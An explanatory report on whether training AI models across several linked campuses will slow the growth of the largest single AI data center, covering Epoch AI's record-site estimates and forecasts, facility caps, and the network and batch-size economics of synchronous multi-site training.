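# Will training AI across several linked campuses stop the largest single AI site from growing?

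## What is the largest single AI site, and why use it as a yardstick for a cap?

An AI data center is a building, or a group of neighbouring buildings, that houses chips for training and running AI models. In November 2026, the data center with the most electrical capacity was in New Carlisle, Indiana, where Amazon operates chips for the AI developer Anthropic. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI data centers through satellite images and public records, estimated that the site's computing equipment could draw 1,037 megawatts, enough for a mid-sized city such as San Diego. Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by the AI developer SpaceXAI, had the most computing capacity.

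Most training still happens at a single site, but some developers have begun to spread the training of one model over several sites joined by fast network links. Google reports doing this for its Gemini models, and Microsoft designed its Fairwater data centers for the purpose. This matters to anyone who wants to limit AI development by law or treaty, because a simple way to do so is to cap the size of any one site. If linking catches on, the largest site might stop growing, or it might keep growing but no longer be a useful basis for a cap.

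### Buildings, sites, clusters and runs

An AI site, or campus, is one contiguous property, however many buildings are on it. A company with four buildings full of AI chips on one property and two more on another property 300 kilometres away has two sites. If it networks the chips in three of the four buildings so that they can all work on the same model, those chips form a cluster. If it starts training a model on them in March and finishes in June, that continuous effort is a training run. If it later connects all six buildings, it has one cluster on two sites. The record site is the site with the most computing capacity in the world at a given date.

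Epoch AI, which keeps a list of the record holders, notes that the largest data center is not necessarily the largest training cluster, since an owner may divide one site among many jobs or join several sites for one. Colossus 2, for example, serves three companies (SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding-software firm Cursor), so a single training run need not occupy all of it.

Where one site ends and another begins depends on the definition. The policy newsletter Slow Boring gives an example from Loudoun County, Virginia, where a Greek restaurant and a concrete-coatings business separate two data centers of the same company, and adds that "data center" is not really a category in US federal regulation. The contiguous-property test counts the two data centers as separate sites. Epoch AI's rule could count them as one, because it groups buildings that share a hardware owner or operator and are,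 as a rule of thumb, less than 10 kilometres apart, whether or not a network connects them. The choice of rule can change which site is the largest. Meta's Prometheus twice held the computing record in the first half of 2026, but Epoch AI's *Methodology* refers to "one of the sites" of Prometheus. A strict one-property rule would count its parts separately, and the record might then have stayed with another company.

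### Gigawatts and H100-equivalents

Electrical power is one of two common measures of a site's size, and is given in megawatts or gigawatts (a gigawatt, or GW, is a billion watts). IT power covers only the computing hardware, while total facility power includes cooling and other overhead, which typically add another 20 to 50 percent. A cap written in gigawatts would have to specify which of these it uses.

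The other measure is computing capacity, usually given in H100-equivalents. This is the number of Nvidia H100 chips, a widely used model from 2022, that would match the peak performance of the site's chips. Epoch AI adds up the peak 8-bit operations per second of all the chips on a site and divides by the H100's figure, about 1.98 × 10¹⁵. Eight-bit numbers are a low-precision format that, as far as Epoch AI knows, most of the largest training runs now use. The peak figures come from chip data sheets, and real training reaches only a fraction of them.

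The two measures can rank sites differently because newer chip designs do more computing per watt. Comparing Epoch AI's November 2026 figures with those in its *Huawei Horinger*, an entry on a Chinese site that uses Huawei's own chips, shows how much this varies between sites. The last column is simple division.

| Site | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
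| New Carlisle (Amazon) | 1,037 | 818,000 | about 790 |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 946 | 1,112,000 | about 1,180 |
| Stargate Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | 824 | 1,019,000 | about 1,240 |
| Horinger (Huawei) | 170 | 81,000 | about 480 |

New Carlisle ranks first in power but third in computing. How much computing a site gets from its power depends on when its chips were made as well as which type they are. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) lists two 40-megawatt machines: Frontier, a US government system that led its ranking in 2022, with about 14,600 H100-equivalents, and a Meta cluster from 2024 with about 24,600. Across the leading systems of 2019 to 2025 in that paper, computing per watt improved 1.34-fold a year. At that rate, a site held to a fixed number of megawatts could still do about 2.4 times as much computing after three years of replacing its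 chips. This improvement is also why, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the computing record has been doubling every seven months and the power record only every ten.

Outsiders usually know a site's power better than its computing capacity. For most sites, Epoch AI estimates power first, infers which chips the owner was probably buying at the time, and calculates H100-equivalents from there. About 80 percent of its power estimates should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The gap between Colossus 2 and Stargate Abilene is only 9 percent, so it is much less certain which site is largest than roughly how large it is.

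### How many chips train one model

The AI models discussed here are very long lists of numbers, called parameters. Training starts with more or less random values and improves them in small steps. At each step, the chips run the model on a batch of examples, measure how wrong its outputs are, and compute the gradient, which gives the direction to adjust each parameter to reduce the error. They then move every parameter slightly in that direction and repeat the process with the next batch.

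No single chip could do this for a large model in a reasonable time, so developers divide the work. In data parallelism, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes a different part of the batch. With N groups, the first computes a gradient g₁ from its examples, the next computes g₂, and so on. The groups then exchange results and average them:

g = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) / N

Every group applies the same average g to its own copy, so all the copies are identical again when the next step begins. This exchange is called synchronisation. If the groups take equal shares of the batch and the error is a simple average over examples, the result is the same, apart from rounding, as if one machine had processed the whole batch.

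The groups can do this arithmetic at different sites. In practice, they depend on the network between them, because a group that has finished its share must normally wait for the others' gradients before it can continue. Glenn Lockwood, who keeps technical notes on large-scale computing, describes training across clusters as working around connections that are much slower between clusters than inside them. By his account, Google did this for Gemini by giving each group of 4,096 chips one copy of the model and using data parallelism between the groups, some of which were in different data centers.

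### Why look at the largest site

A facility cap is a legal or treaty limit on the computing capacity or power of one site. Its drafters will probably base the limit on the size of a site that exists or that forecasters expect. For example, they might freeze sites at the size of the largest one on the day of signing, or allow half the size projected for 2028. The size they start from is the cap baseline, and that of the largest existing site is a natural candidate.

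One reason to use the largest AI site as a yardstick is that it is hard to hide. Its densely packed chips give off so much heat that the cooling equipment has to go outdoors, where satellites can photograph it, usually beside rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Owners also file for air-quality and building permits, many of which local governments publish. Epoch AI can estimate how much power the computers use from the number and size of the fans, and check the result against other evidence. Its six separate estimates for Stargate Abilene ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and it settled on 147. Amazon's sites are harder to measure this way because their standard design shows no obvious cooling fans from outside, and Epoch AI's database covers an estimated 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. But most of the missing capacity is at smaller sites,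 which matter less when looking for the largest.

Outsiders cannot observe a training run in this way. Even with a perfect estimate of a site's capacity, Epoch AI notes, they sometimes cannot tell who uses it or how much of it each customer has. Pilz and colleagues met this problem when they had to decide what to count as one AI supercomputer. They rejected single buildings because well-connected chips often fill several buildings on a campus, and a fixed radius of 2 or 5 miles because they did not know most machines' exact locations. The definition closest to what a regulator would care about was any system able to train a large model, regardless of distance, but it required details of network connections that public reports almost never give. They chose the contiguous campus because it suited the available data, and noted as a limitation that it misses runs spread over several campuses.

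The remaining reason is that the largest site has served as a stand-in for the largest training run anyone could carry out. The number of operations in a run equals the combined peak speed of the chips, times the share of that peak they achieve, times the length of the run. A site with one million H100-equivalents, working at 40 percent of its peak for 90 days, would perform about 6 × 10²⁷ operations. As long as all the chips in a run have to be at one site, no run can go faster than the largest site allows. A run can still last longer, and Pilz and colleagues report that the length of the largest runs grew by a factor of 1.4 a year. A cap on site size therefore limits how fast a run can go, but not how many operations it can eventually perform.

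The largest site was always a loose stand-in for the largest training run. The same authors estimate that between 2019 and 2025, the largest company-owned machines had about ten times the computing performance that the largest known training runs needed, so a cap at the level of the record site would have stopped none of those runs. The record site gave only an upper bound on the size of a run, and even that depends on training staying in one place. In late 2025, Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* gave a best guess that single-site training would remain the norm for two more years, because sites were growing fast enough to hold the largest runs, but called this "far from clear".

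### Two claims to keep apart

The question whether linked training will "stop" the largest site runs together two claims that call for different evidence.

The slowdown claim is that the record site grows more slowly than its past trend because developers link campuses. Slower growth alone would not establish this, because it could have another cause. Pilz and colleagues, for instance, expect electricity to become the main constraint on growth and companies to respond by training across several sites. In that account, the power shortage slows the site's growth, and linking lets training continue despite it. The slowdown claim is true only if the site would have grown larger without the option of linking.

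The displacement claim is that the record site no longer hosts the largest training run, whether or not the site keeps growing. Satellite images cannot settle this claim, because it concerns how developers use their chips, not how many they install.

Displacement and slowdown can each happen without the other. Suppose the record site has 1 million H100-equivalents today, and the past trend would bring it to 3 million in a year. Displacement happens without slowdown if its owner reaches 3 million on schedule while a rival links four campuses of 1 million each and trains a single model on all of them. The record site has kept to the trend, but the largest run is elsewhere. For slowdown without displacement, suppose instead that every developer trusts linking enough to split its next expansion among several properties, and the record site reaches only 1.5 million. The links then prove too unreliable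 for the most demanding models, so the developers go back to training those inside the record site.

A cap drafted today at the projected 3 million per site would fail in both cases, for different reasons. In the first case, the rival's training run would use 4 million, but each of its campuses would be at only a third of the limit. In the second, the cap would restrain nobody because it would be twice the size of the largest site built, though an inspector at that site would at least be where the largest run takes place.

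## How fast has the largest site grown, and where is it heading by 2030?

The largest site's past growth rate provides a baseline for judging whether its growth is slowing. In June 2026, Epoch AI published a list of the sites that had held the computing record since August 2024, with an estimate of the capacity at each step. The last two rows below come from its later updates.

| Date | Record site | H100-equivalents |
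|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Papillion (Google) | 80,000 |
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 (SpaceXAI) | 100,000 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle (Amazon) | 300,000 |
| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 370,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 470,000 |
| February 2026 | Prometheus (Meta) | 490,000 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 690,000 |
| May 2026 | Prometheus | 760,000 |
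| June 2026 | Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 1,112,000 |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 |

The record for largest site grew almost 15-fold between September 2024 and November 2026, in uneven steps. Most of these steps came from new buildings or chips at a site that was already running, so the lead can change quickly. New Carlisle regained the lead in March 2026, less than four weeks after losing it to Prometheus.

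### How Epoch AI arrives at a growth rate

Epoch AI based its June 2026 figure for the record holder on company disclosures and satellite images. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* starts with a document that the owner filed for its stock-market listing, which describes about 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips in a first group, 110,000 of the newer GB300 in a second, and at least 220,000 more GB300 in an expansion. Each of these chips matches about 2.5 H100s in peak speed, so 440,000 chips come to 1.1 million H100-equivalents. To check that the expansion was running by mid-June, Epoch AI looked at the equipment outside the buildings. The cooling units could serve about 850 MW of computing hardware and the gas turbines could supply about 900 MW, roughly what that many chips need. Few owners disclose this much, so the figures for most other sites are less certain.

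Epoch AI then fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the record sizes. Anything that multiplies by the same factor every year forms a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and the slope of the line gives the factor. The result was

S(t) = S₀ × 3.3ᵗ

where S₀ is the size at the start and t is the time in years. The doubling time is ln 2 / ln 3.3, or 0.58 years, which is seven months.

This rate is based on about ten data points, each of which is an estimate. Epoch AI expects its estimates for record holders to be within a factor of 1.3 on capacity and within three months on the date 80 percent of the time. For other sites it allows a factor of 1.5 and six months. To test the effect of these errors, it randomly shifted the data by such amounts 1,000 times, each time reidentifying the record holders and refitting the line. The growth rate was 2.3 times a year at the 5th percentile and 5.1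 times at the 95th. Epoch AI calls this an illustrative range, not a true confidence interval. It accounts for errors in measuring the sites, but not for the possibility that growth stops being exponential.

The measured growth rate also depends on the starting date. Epoch AI started from the launch of Colossus 1 because the AI investment boom began to deliver finished data centers then. Over the longer period from 2019 to 2025, Pilz and colleagues found that the computing performance of the leading machines grew more slowly, by a factor of 2.5 a year according to Epoch AI's summary, while their power needs doubled every year.

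The record site's power has also grown faster since 2024, doubling every ten months, or 2.3-fold a year. Its computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year, which implies that computing per watt has risen about 1.4-fold a year, close to the 1.34 that Pilz and colleagues measured. Most of the growth in computing has therefore come from a larger electricity supply, and the rest from more efficient chips.

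### The pause that Epoch AI forecast

In June, Epoch AI also reviewed every known site that could plausibly take the record by 2028, and concluded that growth was about to stall. It expected Colossus 2 to reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026, and no site to be meaningfully larger until the second half of 2027. Google's Goodnight site in Texas would then reach 2.0 million in October 2027, QTS Cedar Rapids in Iowa 3.5 million in November, and Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana 3.7 million in January 2028. Epoch AI described this as a return to trend, but the fitted line is at 5.2 million in January 2028, and Hyperion would have been near the lower edge of the 90 percent prediction band.

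The stall has not happened so far. Colossus 2 reached 1.1 million slightly early, in mid-June. Epoch AI still listed it at 1,112,000 on 27 November 2026, but by 30 November the figure was 1,475,000, with 1,246 MW of IT power. That put the site ahead of New Carlisle in power as well as computing. The fitted line reaches about 1.5 million in the first week of December, so the record is almost exactly on trend, whereas the June forecast would have put it a quarter below. No other site has overtaken Colossus 2, so the forecast still holds as Epoch AI worded it, but anyone drafting a cap who took it to mean that the record would stay at 1.1 million until late 2027 would have been wrong within six months. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, from late 2025, was more accurate, with a forecast of 1.4 million for Colossus 2 in 2026.

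Colossus 2 will probably grow further. In August, Epoch AI projected 1.82 million H100-equivalents and 1,531 MW for February 2027, when it expected a third building to open. The trend line for that month is at 1.9 million. Two recent reports also point to expansion:

- According to The Nashville Focal's *Musk's Colossus 2 AI Data Center Now Drawing Power From TVA Grid* (2026), the site has connected to the regional grid and added nearly a gigawatt of demand. Some of this may replace power from its gas turbines.
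- According to ServerNews' *Spam и Gun Range* (2026), Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI, announced two more data centers for the project by the end of the year, in Southaven, Mississippi, across the state line from Memphis. Epoch AI's rule of thumb of 10 kilometres could count them as part of Colossus 2, while a one-property rule might not.

Musk's dates can be too early. In January 2026 he announced that Colossus 2 had reached 1 GW, but satellite images at the time showed cooling for only 350 MW, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. Epoch AI estimates that the site was at 946 MW in June and passed 1 GW only in the autumn.

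Other sites that Epoch AI expected to be among the largest in 2026 grew on schedule or behind it. Stargate Abilene reached 1.0 million on the forecast date, 1 November. New Carlisle was due to reach 0.82 million in June but got there in October, according to Epoch AI's dataset change log, *AI data centers updates*. Prometheus was due to reach 1.0 million in October but had 0.77 million at the end of November.

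The forecasts for late 2027 have changed more. The latest projections come from Epoch AI's *Goodnight* (July 2026), *QTS Cedar Rapids* (23 November) and *Meta Hyperion* (27 November).

| Site | Projection in June 2026 | Latest projection |
|---|---|---|
| Goodnight | 2.0 million in October 2027 | 2.0 million in late 2027 |
| QTS Cedar Rapids | 1.0 million in November 2026, 3.5 million in November 2027 | 0.5 million at the end of 2026, 2.3 million in November 2027 |
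| Meta Hyperion | 3.7 million in January 2028 | 2.8 million at the end of 2028, 5.2 million at the end of 2029 |

Cedar Rapids and Hyperion fell back for different reasons. Epoch AI revised its chip estimate for Cedar Rapids on 30 October, when it listed Meta as a speculative owner, assumed fewer of Nvidia's coming Rubin chips and added about 200,000 of the older B300. It logged no change in the site's projected power, and in October the first three buildings looked complete from outside, with all their chillers in place. At Hyperion, the buildings are also well advanced, but Epoch AI now expects them to open only when the gas-fired power stations beside them do, in 2028 and 2029.

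As a result, the slow period has moved. The record stayed on trend through 2026 and is now projected to fall below it during 2027. If the latest projections hold, Cedar Rapids will be the largest site in November 2027 with 2.3 million, about half the trend's 4.5 million and only 1.5 times the record a year earlier. Epoch AI no longer projects a return to trend at the start of 2028.

Two other sites could bring the next large increases. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* puts that campus at 4.5 million in May 2028, against a trend value of about 8 million. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* puts that site at 5.1 million at the end of 2028, against about 17 million. Both dates are uncertain. For Wisconsin, in May 2026 Epoch AI saw crews levelling the ground for nine more buildings and added an average construction time of two years. For New Mexico, it took the completion date in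 a stormwater permit, the end of 2027, and added a year because so little had been built. If the permit date is right, the record could be at 4 to 5 million by January 2028, close to the trend.

### Extending the trend to the end of 2029

At 3.3 times a year, the trend would rise from 5.2 million in January 2028 to about 57 million at the end of 2029. The uncertainty in the growth rate compounds. Starting from the fitted size in June 2026, growth of 2.3 times a year gives about 16 million by then, and growth of 5.1 times a year gives about 270 million.

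The electricity these numbers imply is a useful check on them. Colossus 2 gets about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from each gigawatt of IT power, using GB200 and GB300 chips. With the same chips, 57 million H100-equivalents would need 48 GW of IT power, or around 60 GW with cooling and other overhead. For comparison, Epoch AI puts peak demand at about 31 GW in New York State and 19 GW in the Netherlands. At the $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power in Epoch AI's cost model, the site would cost about $1.8 trillion.

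A site filled in 2029 would use more efficient chips than those of 2026, however. Epoch AI's projection for Stargate New Mexico implies about 2.9 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt at the end of 2028, two and a half times as many as at Colossus 2. At that efficiency, 57 million H100-equivalents would need 20 GW of IT power. If efficiency improved for one more year at the past rate of 1.34 to 1.43 times a year, each gigawatt would support about 4 million, and the site would need 14 or 15 GW, or 16 to 20 GW with overhead. That is still about the peak demand of the Netherlands on one property, and it would cost more than $500 billion. This estimate is also favourable because it assumes that every chip is of the newest generation, while real sites fill up over several years.

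Extrapolating the power record gives a similar result. If the largest site's power kept doubling every ten months from 1.25 GW in November 2026, it would reach about 16 GW at the end of 2029. The computing trend can therefore continue only if the power trend does too, or if chips improve much faster than before. To fit 57 million into a site with 5 GW of IT power, computing per watt would have to double every year, which is well above the range of past improvement.

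The longer, slower trend from Pilz and colleagues is easier to keep up with. They extrapolate that the largest machine in 2030 will need 9 GW and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. If the record grew 2.5 times a year from the current size of Colossus 2, it would reach about 25 million at the end of 2029 and take 6 to 9 GW of IT power with the better chips.

### What developers have announced for 2028 and after

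The largest planned site that Epoch AI tracks is Fairwater Wisconsin, at 2,263 MW in 2028, according to its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. This figure is not a forecast of the record in 2029. Epoch AI includes a planned site only once construction has begun and completion looks likely, so its data extend only two to three years ahead. The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, so the site that holds the record at the end of 2029 could still be empty land at the start of 2028. Hyperion's projected 5.2 million is the most that Epoch AI can currently trace to a particular place by the end of 2029, and later projects could exceed it.

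Announced plans go further, but few single sites come near the size that the trend requires. Two have a stated target of 5 GW.

**Meta's Hyperion** campus is planned to have 5 GW of IT capacity when complete, according to Louisiana Economic Development's announcement, *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project*. In March 2026, Meta agreed with the utility Entergy on seven new gas-fired power stations in addition to three approved earlier, for a total of 7.5 GW (Fortune, 2026). That would be enough for 5 GW of computing hardware and its overhead. But no chips were running there in November 2026, and Epoch AI expects only 2.1 GW of IT power by the end of 2029. Its projection for 2028 is 1.1 GW, down from 1.6 GW in its ranking three weeks earlier.

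**The UAE–US campus in Abu Dhabi** is planned to reach 5 GW and cover 10 square miles. The Emirati company G42 is building it with American partners. Epoch AI notes that construction has begun on a first gigawatt for OpenAI. In June, it expected the first 0.25 million H100-equivalents there in December 2026 and 2.0 million in January 2028. Its data include no comparable schedule for the other 4 GW.

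Larger figures in the news can refer to a whole company rather than a single site. SpaceX, for example, aims for about 13 GW in 2027 and has 3.6 GW under construction across several sites, according to *Elon Is Doing It Again* (Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2026), an article in the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis. Even if SpaceX meets its target, its largest site may be far smaller than 13 GW.

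Many somewhat smaller campuses have also been announced. Keenable's *138.5 announced gigawatts* (2026) lists 55 planned or existing American campuses of at least 1 GW as of August 2026. It is a machine-compiled census, so it is a weak source for any individual project. The campuses would average 2.5 GW at completion. Their total of 138.5 GW, which includes projects that are only proposals, is almost seven times the present capacity of all 99 sites in Epoch AI's database. Projects under construction may not be finished either. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*, a review of OpenAI's American sites, gives examples of what can go wrong, including OpenAI's withdrawal from an expansion at Abilene and a ban on future data centers in Lordstown, Ohio.

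We can use these plans to estimate roughly how much the growth trend must change. The table compares four possibilities for the largest site at the end of 2029. The two middle rows assume 2.9 to 4.2 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt, the range calculated above for 2028 and 2029 chips.

| Record site at the end of 2029 | H100-equivalents | Share of trend | Yearly growth from November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
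| Hyperion as Epoch AI projects it, 2.1 GW | 5 million | 9% | 1.5 times |
| A site with 5 GW of IT power | 15–21 million | 26–37% | 2.1–2.4 times |
| A site with 10 GW of IT power | 29–42 million | 51–74% | 2.6–3.0 times |
| The fitted trend, 14–20 GW | 57 million | 100% | 3.3 times |

A 5 GW site finished by the end of 2029 would have more than twice the power that Epoch AI expects at Hyperion by then, but it would still leave the record at about a third of its trend value. Growth could therefore fall from 3.3 to about 2.3 times a year even if no developer linked two campuses, because nobody could supply enough electricity to one place in time. A test of whether linking campuses slows growth should therefore compare the record site with the largest site its builders could have powered, not with the 3.3-fold trend.

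## How can distant campuses train one model in step, and what does it cost?

A developer that cannot get 10 GW at one site could train one model across several sites that each have a few hundred megawatts to spare. The simplest way is synchronous training, a form of data parallelism in which each site takes the place of a group of chips and the sites exchange data after every step. How much this slows training depends mostly on how long the sites take to exchange data compared with how long they compute.

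### One training step on four sites

Suppose fibre links connect four sites, A to D, in a ring. The training software splits the batch among them in proportion to their computing capacity, so that they finish at about the same time. Each site computes a gradient from its share, and all four apply the average of these gradients, weighted by the number of examples each site processed.

Forming this average is the most demanding step because each gradient contains one number for every parameter in the model. If every site sent its whole gradient to every other site, the traffic would grow with each site that joined.

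A procedure called ring all-reduce avoids this. Each site cuts its gradient into four parts. Site A sends its part 1 to B, which adds its own part 1 and sends the sum to C. C does the same and sends the new sum to D, which adds its own part 1 to complete the total. Parts 2, 3 and 4 start at B, C and D at the same time and travel round the ring in the same way, so no link is idle. After three hops each site holds the total for one part, and three more hops carry every total to all four sites.

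By then each site has sent six quarters of a gradient. With N sites, each sends 2(N − 1)/N gradients, which is always less than two. If the sites send half the data clockwise and half anticlockwise, each link carries a little less than one gradient in each direction.

### Which kinds of parallelism can cross a long link

Data parallelism suits long links because it needs only one exchange per step, and the chips can keep computing during most of it. The chips calculate the gradient backwards, from the model's last layer to its first. As soon as the last layer's part is ready, the network can start sending it while the chips work on the layer before. *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, describes this exchange as off the critical path, because the rest of the backward calculation does not need its result.

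Tensor parallelism divides the arithmetic inside each layer among several chips, which must combine their intermediate results, called activations, before they can continue. In the textbook's simplified model, this happens four times per layer, twice on the way forward and twice on the way back. A model with 100 layers would need 400 exchanges for each pass forward and back. If a signal takes 10 milliseconds to reach the other site, the chips would spend four seconds of each pass waiting, and more bandwidth would not shorten the wait.

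Pipeline parallelism falls in between. It gives each group of chips a run of consecutive layers, so site A might compute the first half of the model and site B the second. Only the activations at the boundary cross the link. According to *GeoPipe* (2025), this traffic is predictable and infrequent enough for training between data centers, but the distance adds idle time for the chips. *Bandwidth-Aware and Cost-Efficient Pipeline Parallel Scheduling in Geo-Distributed LLM Training* (Zhang, Liu and Xu, 2026) also describes the method as needing little communication, though uneven bandwidth between regions can stall the whole pipeline. *PowerScale* (Mehboob and Zink, 2026), however, calls it inefficient and brittle over an ordinary wide-area network (WAN), which joins distant sites.

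Developers already combine several of these methods inside one building. According to *Agora* (2026), Meta trained its Llama 3 405B model on 16,384 H100s with tensor, pipeline and data parallelism, plus a fourth method that splits long texts. To spread such a run over several sites, developers therefore mainly need to choose which of these methods will split the work across the long link between sites.

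Data parallelism requires every site to hold the whole model in memory. According to the textbook, a common training method uses about 10 bytes of memory per parameter, so a model with 72 trillion parameters needs 720 terabytes, or the memory of 7,500 chips with 96 gigabytes each. That is a small fraction of the chips at a large site, so this requirement would not stop a developer from using sites far smaller than today's largest.

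### How long an exchange may take

The time for one exchange is roughly

synchronisation time ≈ latency + gradient size / bandwidth

Latency is how long a signal takes to travel, and bandwidth is how much data the link carries per second. Mehboob and Zink use the same formula and add that the other sites must wait for the slowest one. Their chips still draw about 25 to 35 percent of their peak power while they wait.

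The links between campuses matter because the campuses must exchange gradients after every training step. An office internet connection with a bandwidth of 10 gigabits per second and a latency of 100 milliseconds takes about one second to send the gradient of a model with 560 million parameters, at 16 bits per parameter. For a model with 72 trillion parameters, it would take 32 hours.

The other quantity is the computing time per step:

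time per step = length of the run × tokens per batch / total tokens

With a larger batch, the model processes more tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) in each step. Training then takes fewer, longer steps, so the sites exchange gradients less often. If batch size had no limit, a developer could reduce the time lost to distance as much as it liked.

The critical batch size sets a practical limit. A gradient from a few examples is a noisy estimate of the best direction, and more examples make it more accurate. While the batch is small, doubling it roughly halves the number of steps that the model needs. Once the estimate is accurate enough, further examples add little and the chips do much of their work for nothing. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, describe the trade-off with the formula

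D = D_min × (1 + B / B_crit)

where D is the number of tokens needed to reach a given quality with batch size B, D_min is the least that would do, and B_crit is the critical batch size. A run at exactly the critical size needs twice the minimum number of tokens. After training about 400 small models, they found that B_crit grows with roughly the square root of the amount of training data and hardly depends on the size of the model. This favours distant sites, since the largest runs use the most data and can therefore afford the longest steps.

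### Epoch AI's 10 GW example

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* applies these formulas to a hypothetical cluster with a total facility power of 10 GW. Epoch AI picked 23 gas-fired power stations in the eastern United States that stand idle much of the time, each with about 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity. The 23 data centers, one beside each station and joined in a ring by 4,800 km of fibre, could together house 3.7 million of Nvidia's GB200 chips.

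That is about 9.3 million H100-equivalents, more than six times the capacity of Colossus 2 in November 2026. The largest of the 23 sites would have about 720,000, half as many as Colossus 2. If all 23 were built, a cap at the capacity of today's largest site would not limit any of them.

The hypothetical model has 72 trillion parameters, uses 4 trillion of them for each token, and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens in 100 days.

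- **Steps.** Extrapolating from Bergsma and colleagues gives a critical batch size of 1.1 billion tokens. Dividing 2,000 trillion by this gives 1.8 million steps. Over 100 days, each may take 4.8 seconds.
- **Target.** Epoch AI allows the exchange to take up to 5 percent of the computing time, or about 250 milliseconds. In the worst case the run would then last 105 days instead of 100.
- **Latency.** Light in fibre needs 5 microseconds per kilometre, so one trip round the ring takes 24 milliseconds. Switching equipment at the 23 sites adds less than one millisecond.
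- **Transmission.** At 16 bits per parameter, the gradient is 1.15 petabits (a petabit is a million gigabits). A link that carries 6 petabits per second in each direction sends it in about 190 milliseconds.

The exchange therefore takes about 220 milliseconds. Repeated 1.8 million times, it adds four and a half days.

Six petabits per second is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable. Much of a cable's cost is in laying it, though, and adding fibres to a trench is cheap. Epoch AI puts underground installation at $53,000 per kilometre and the 120 pairs of fibre needed at $6,700 per kilometre, which comes to $290 million for the whole ring. About 240 switches at each site add another $120 million, bringing the total to $410 million. The buildings would cost $90 billion and the racks of chips $150 billion, so the network would add less than 0.2 percent to their combined cost.

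This estimate is probably too low because it leaves out transceivers, which convert electrical signals to light and back. Each link needs 7,500 channels of 800 gigabits per second, so the ring would need about 345,000 transceivers. At an illustrative $10,000 each, they would add $3.5 billion. The network would then cost several times as much as Epoch AI estimated, but still less than 2 percent of the cost of the buildings and chips.

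### Which assumptions carry the result

The batch size matters most. Bergsma and colleagues trained models with up to 3.3 billion parameters on up to 549 billion tokens. Epoch AI's hypothetical run uses over 3,600 times as many tokens, so its batch size of 1.1 billion is a very long extrapolation.

Other researchers have fitted formulas for a related quantity, the optimal batch size, which gives the best model for a fixed number of tokens. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (Schaipp, 2026) compares several of these formulas, including one from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. In all of them, the optimum grows with the amount of data, but at different rates. The table below extrapolates three of them to 2,000 trillion tokens and shows how much the 220-millisecond exchange would slow training if the chips sat idle during it. It also includes the largest batch used for training in *SOAP, Muon, and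 Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026).

| Source of the batch size | Tokens per batch | Time per step | Exchange as a share of step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bergsma and colleagues, optimal | 45 million | 0.2 s | about 110% |
| Khona and colleagues, largest tested | 100 million | 0.4 s | about 50% |
| Schaipp, optimal | 305 million | 1.3 s | about 16% |
| Bergsma and colleagues, critical (Epoch AI's choice) | 1.1 billion | 4.8 s | about 4.5% |
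| DeepSeek, optimal | 2.9 billion | 12.5 s | about 2% |

The formulas' estimates differ by a factor of more than 60, and Epoch AI's 5 percent holds only towards the upper end of that range. However, recent work on training methods makes large batches look more realistic. Khona and colleagues, who work at Nvidia, trained a model on 3 trillion tokens with Muon, a newer method for turning gradients into parameter changes. For that much data, Bergsma and colleagues' formula gives a critical batch size of about 56 million tokens, which implies that tripling the batch from 25 to 75 million tokens should require about 60 percent more training data for the same quality. With the larger batch and no extra data, the average score fell only from 62.2 to 61.9 on coding tests and from 82.5 to 81.5 on mathematics tests, while a general-knowledge score rose slightly. The penalty seems to have been smaller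 than the formula implies, although benchmark scores are an imprecise measure.

One reason may be that the formula comes from runs with AdamW, the older standard method, which performed worse with large batches in Nvidia's tests. Another is that large models now often consist of many "experts", and only a few of them process any given token. An expert that handles 3 percent of the tokens is effectively trained on a batch only 3 percent as large. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) argues that the theory behind the critical batch size fails for training schedules now in use. So 1.1 billion could be too low or too high, and nobody has published a run that would show which.

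If 1.1 billion tokens is the critical batch size, about half of the 2,000 trillion tokens only make up for the size of the batch. Most of this waste comes from the number of chips, so a single site with 3.7 million of them would have the same problem. Even with 1.1 billion tokens per batch, each chip gets only about 300 tokens per step. How To Scale Your Model calculates that Google's TPU v5p chips need at least 850 tokens each per step to stay busy with data parallelism alone. A single site therefore could not shrink the batch much further without relying heavily on tensor and pipeline parallelism.

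Epoch AI's assumption about overlap works in the opposite direction. Epoch AI assumes that the chips sit idle during the whole exchange, but in practice they can continue with the backward calculation, which takes about two thirds of the computing time. With perfect overlap, the exchange would add no time as long as it fitted into that period, which it would with batches as small as 75 million tokens. All but the first row of the table would then be workable. Real overlap is less complete, because a site that works through its share of the batch in several passes has a finished gradient only in the last one, which leaves less computing time to overlap with the exchange.

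Numerical precision matters less. With 32 bits per parameter instead of 16, the exchange would take about 410 milliseconds and add eight or nine days to the run. The developer could avoid this delay by doubling the bandwidth, which would cost about $150 million at Epoch AI's prices for fibre and switches. Sending fewer bits, or synchronising only occasionally, would reduce traffic on the link but can change how well the model learns.

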